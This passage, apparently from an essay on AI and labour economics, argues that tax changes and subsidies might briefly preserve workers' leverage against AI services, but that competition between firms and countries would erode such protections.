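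Nobody knows whether steering technology could slow the loss of leverage by that much. Governments could first stop taxing workers more heavily than the machines that compete with them. In the earlier example, this would have kept the $100,000 worker cheaper than the $90,000 AI service. Governments could go further by subsidizing worker-friendly tools. But a company that replaces its staff can undercut one that doesn't, and a country that protects its workers may lose business to one that lets companies replace them. Workers would therefore keep this kind of leverage only until a competitor, at home or abroad, found it profitable to do without them.
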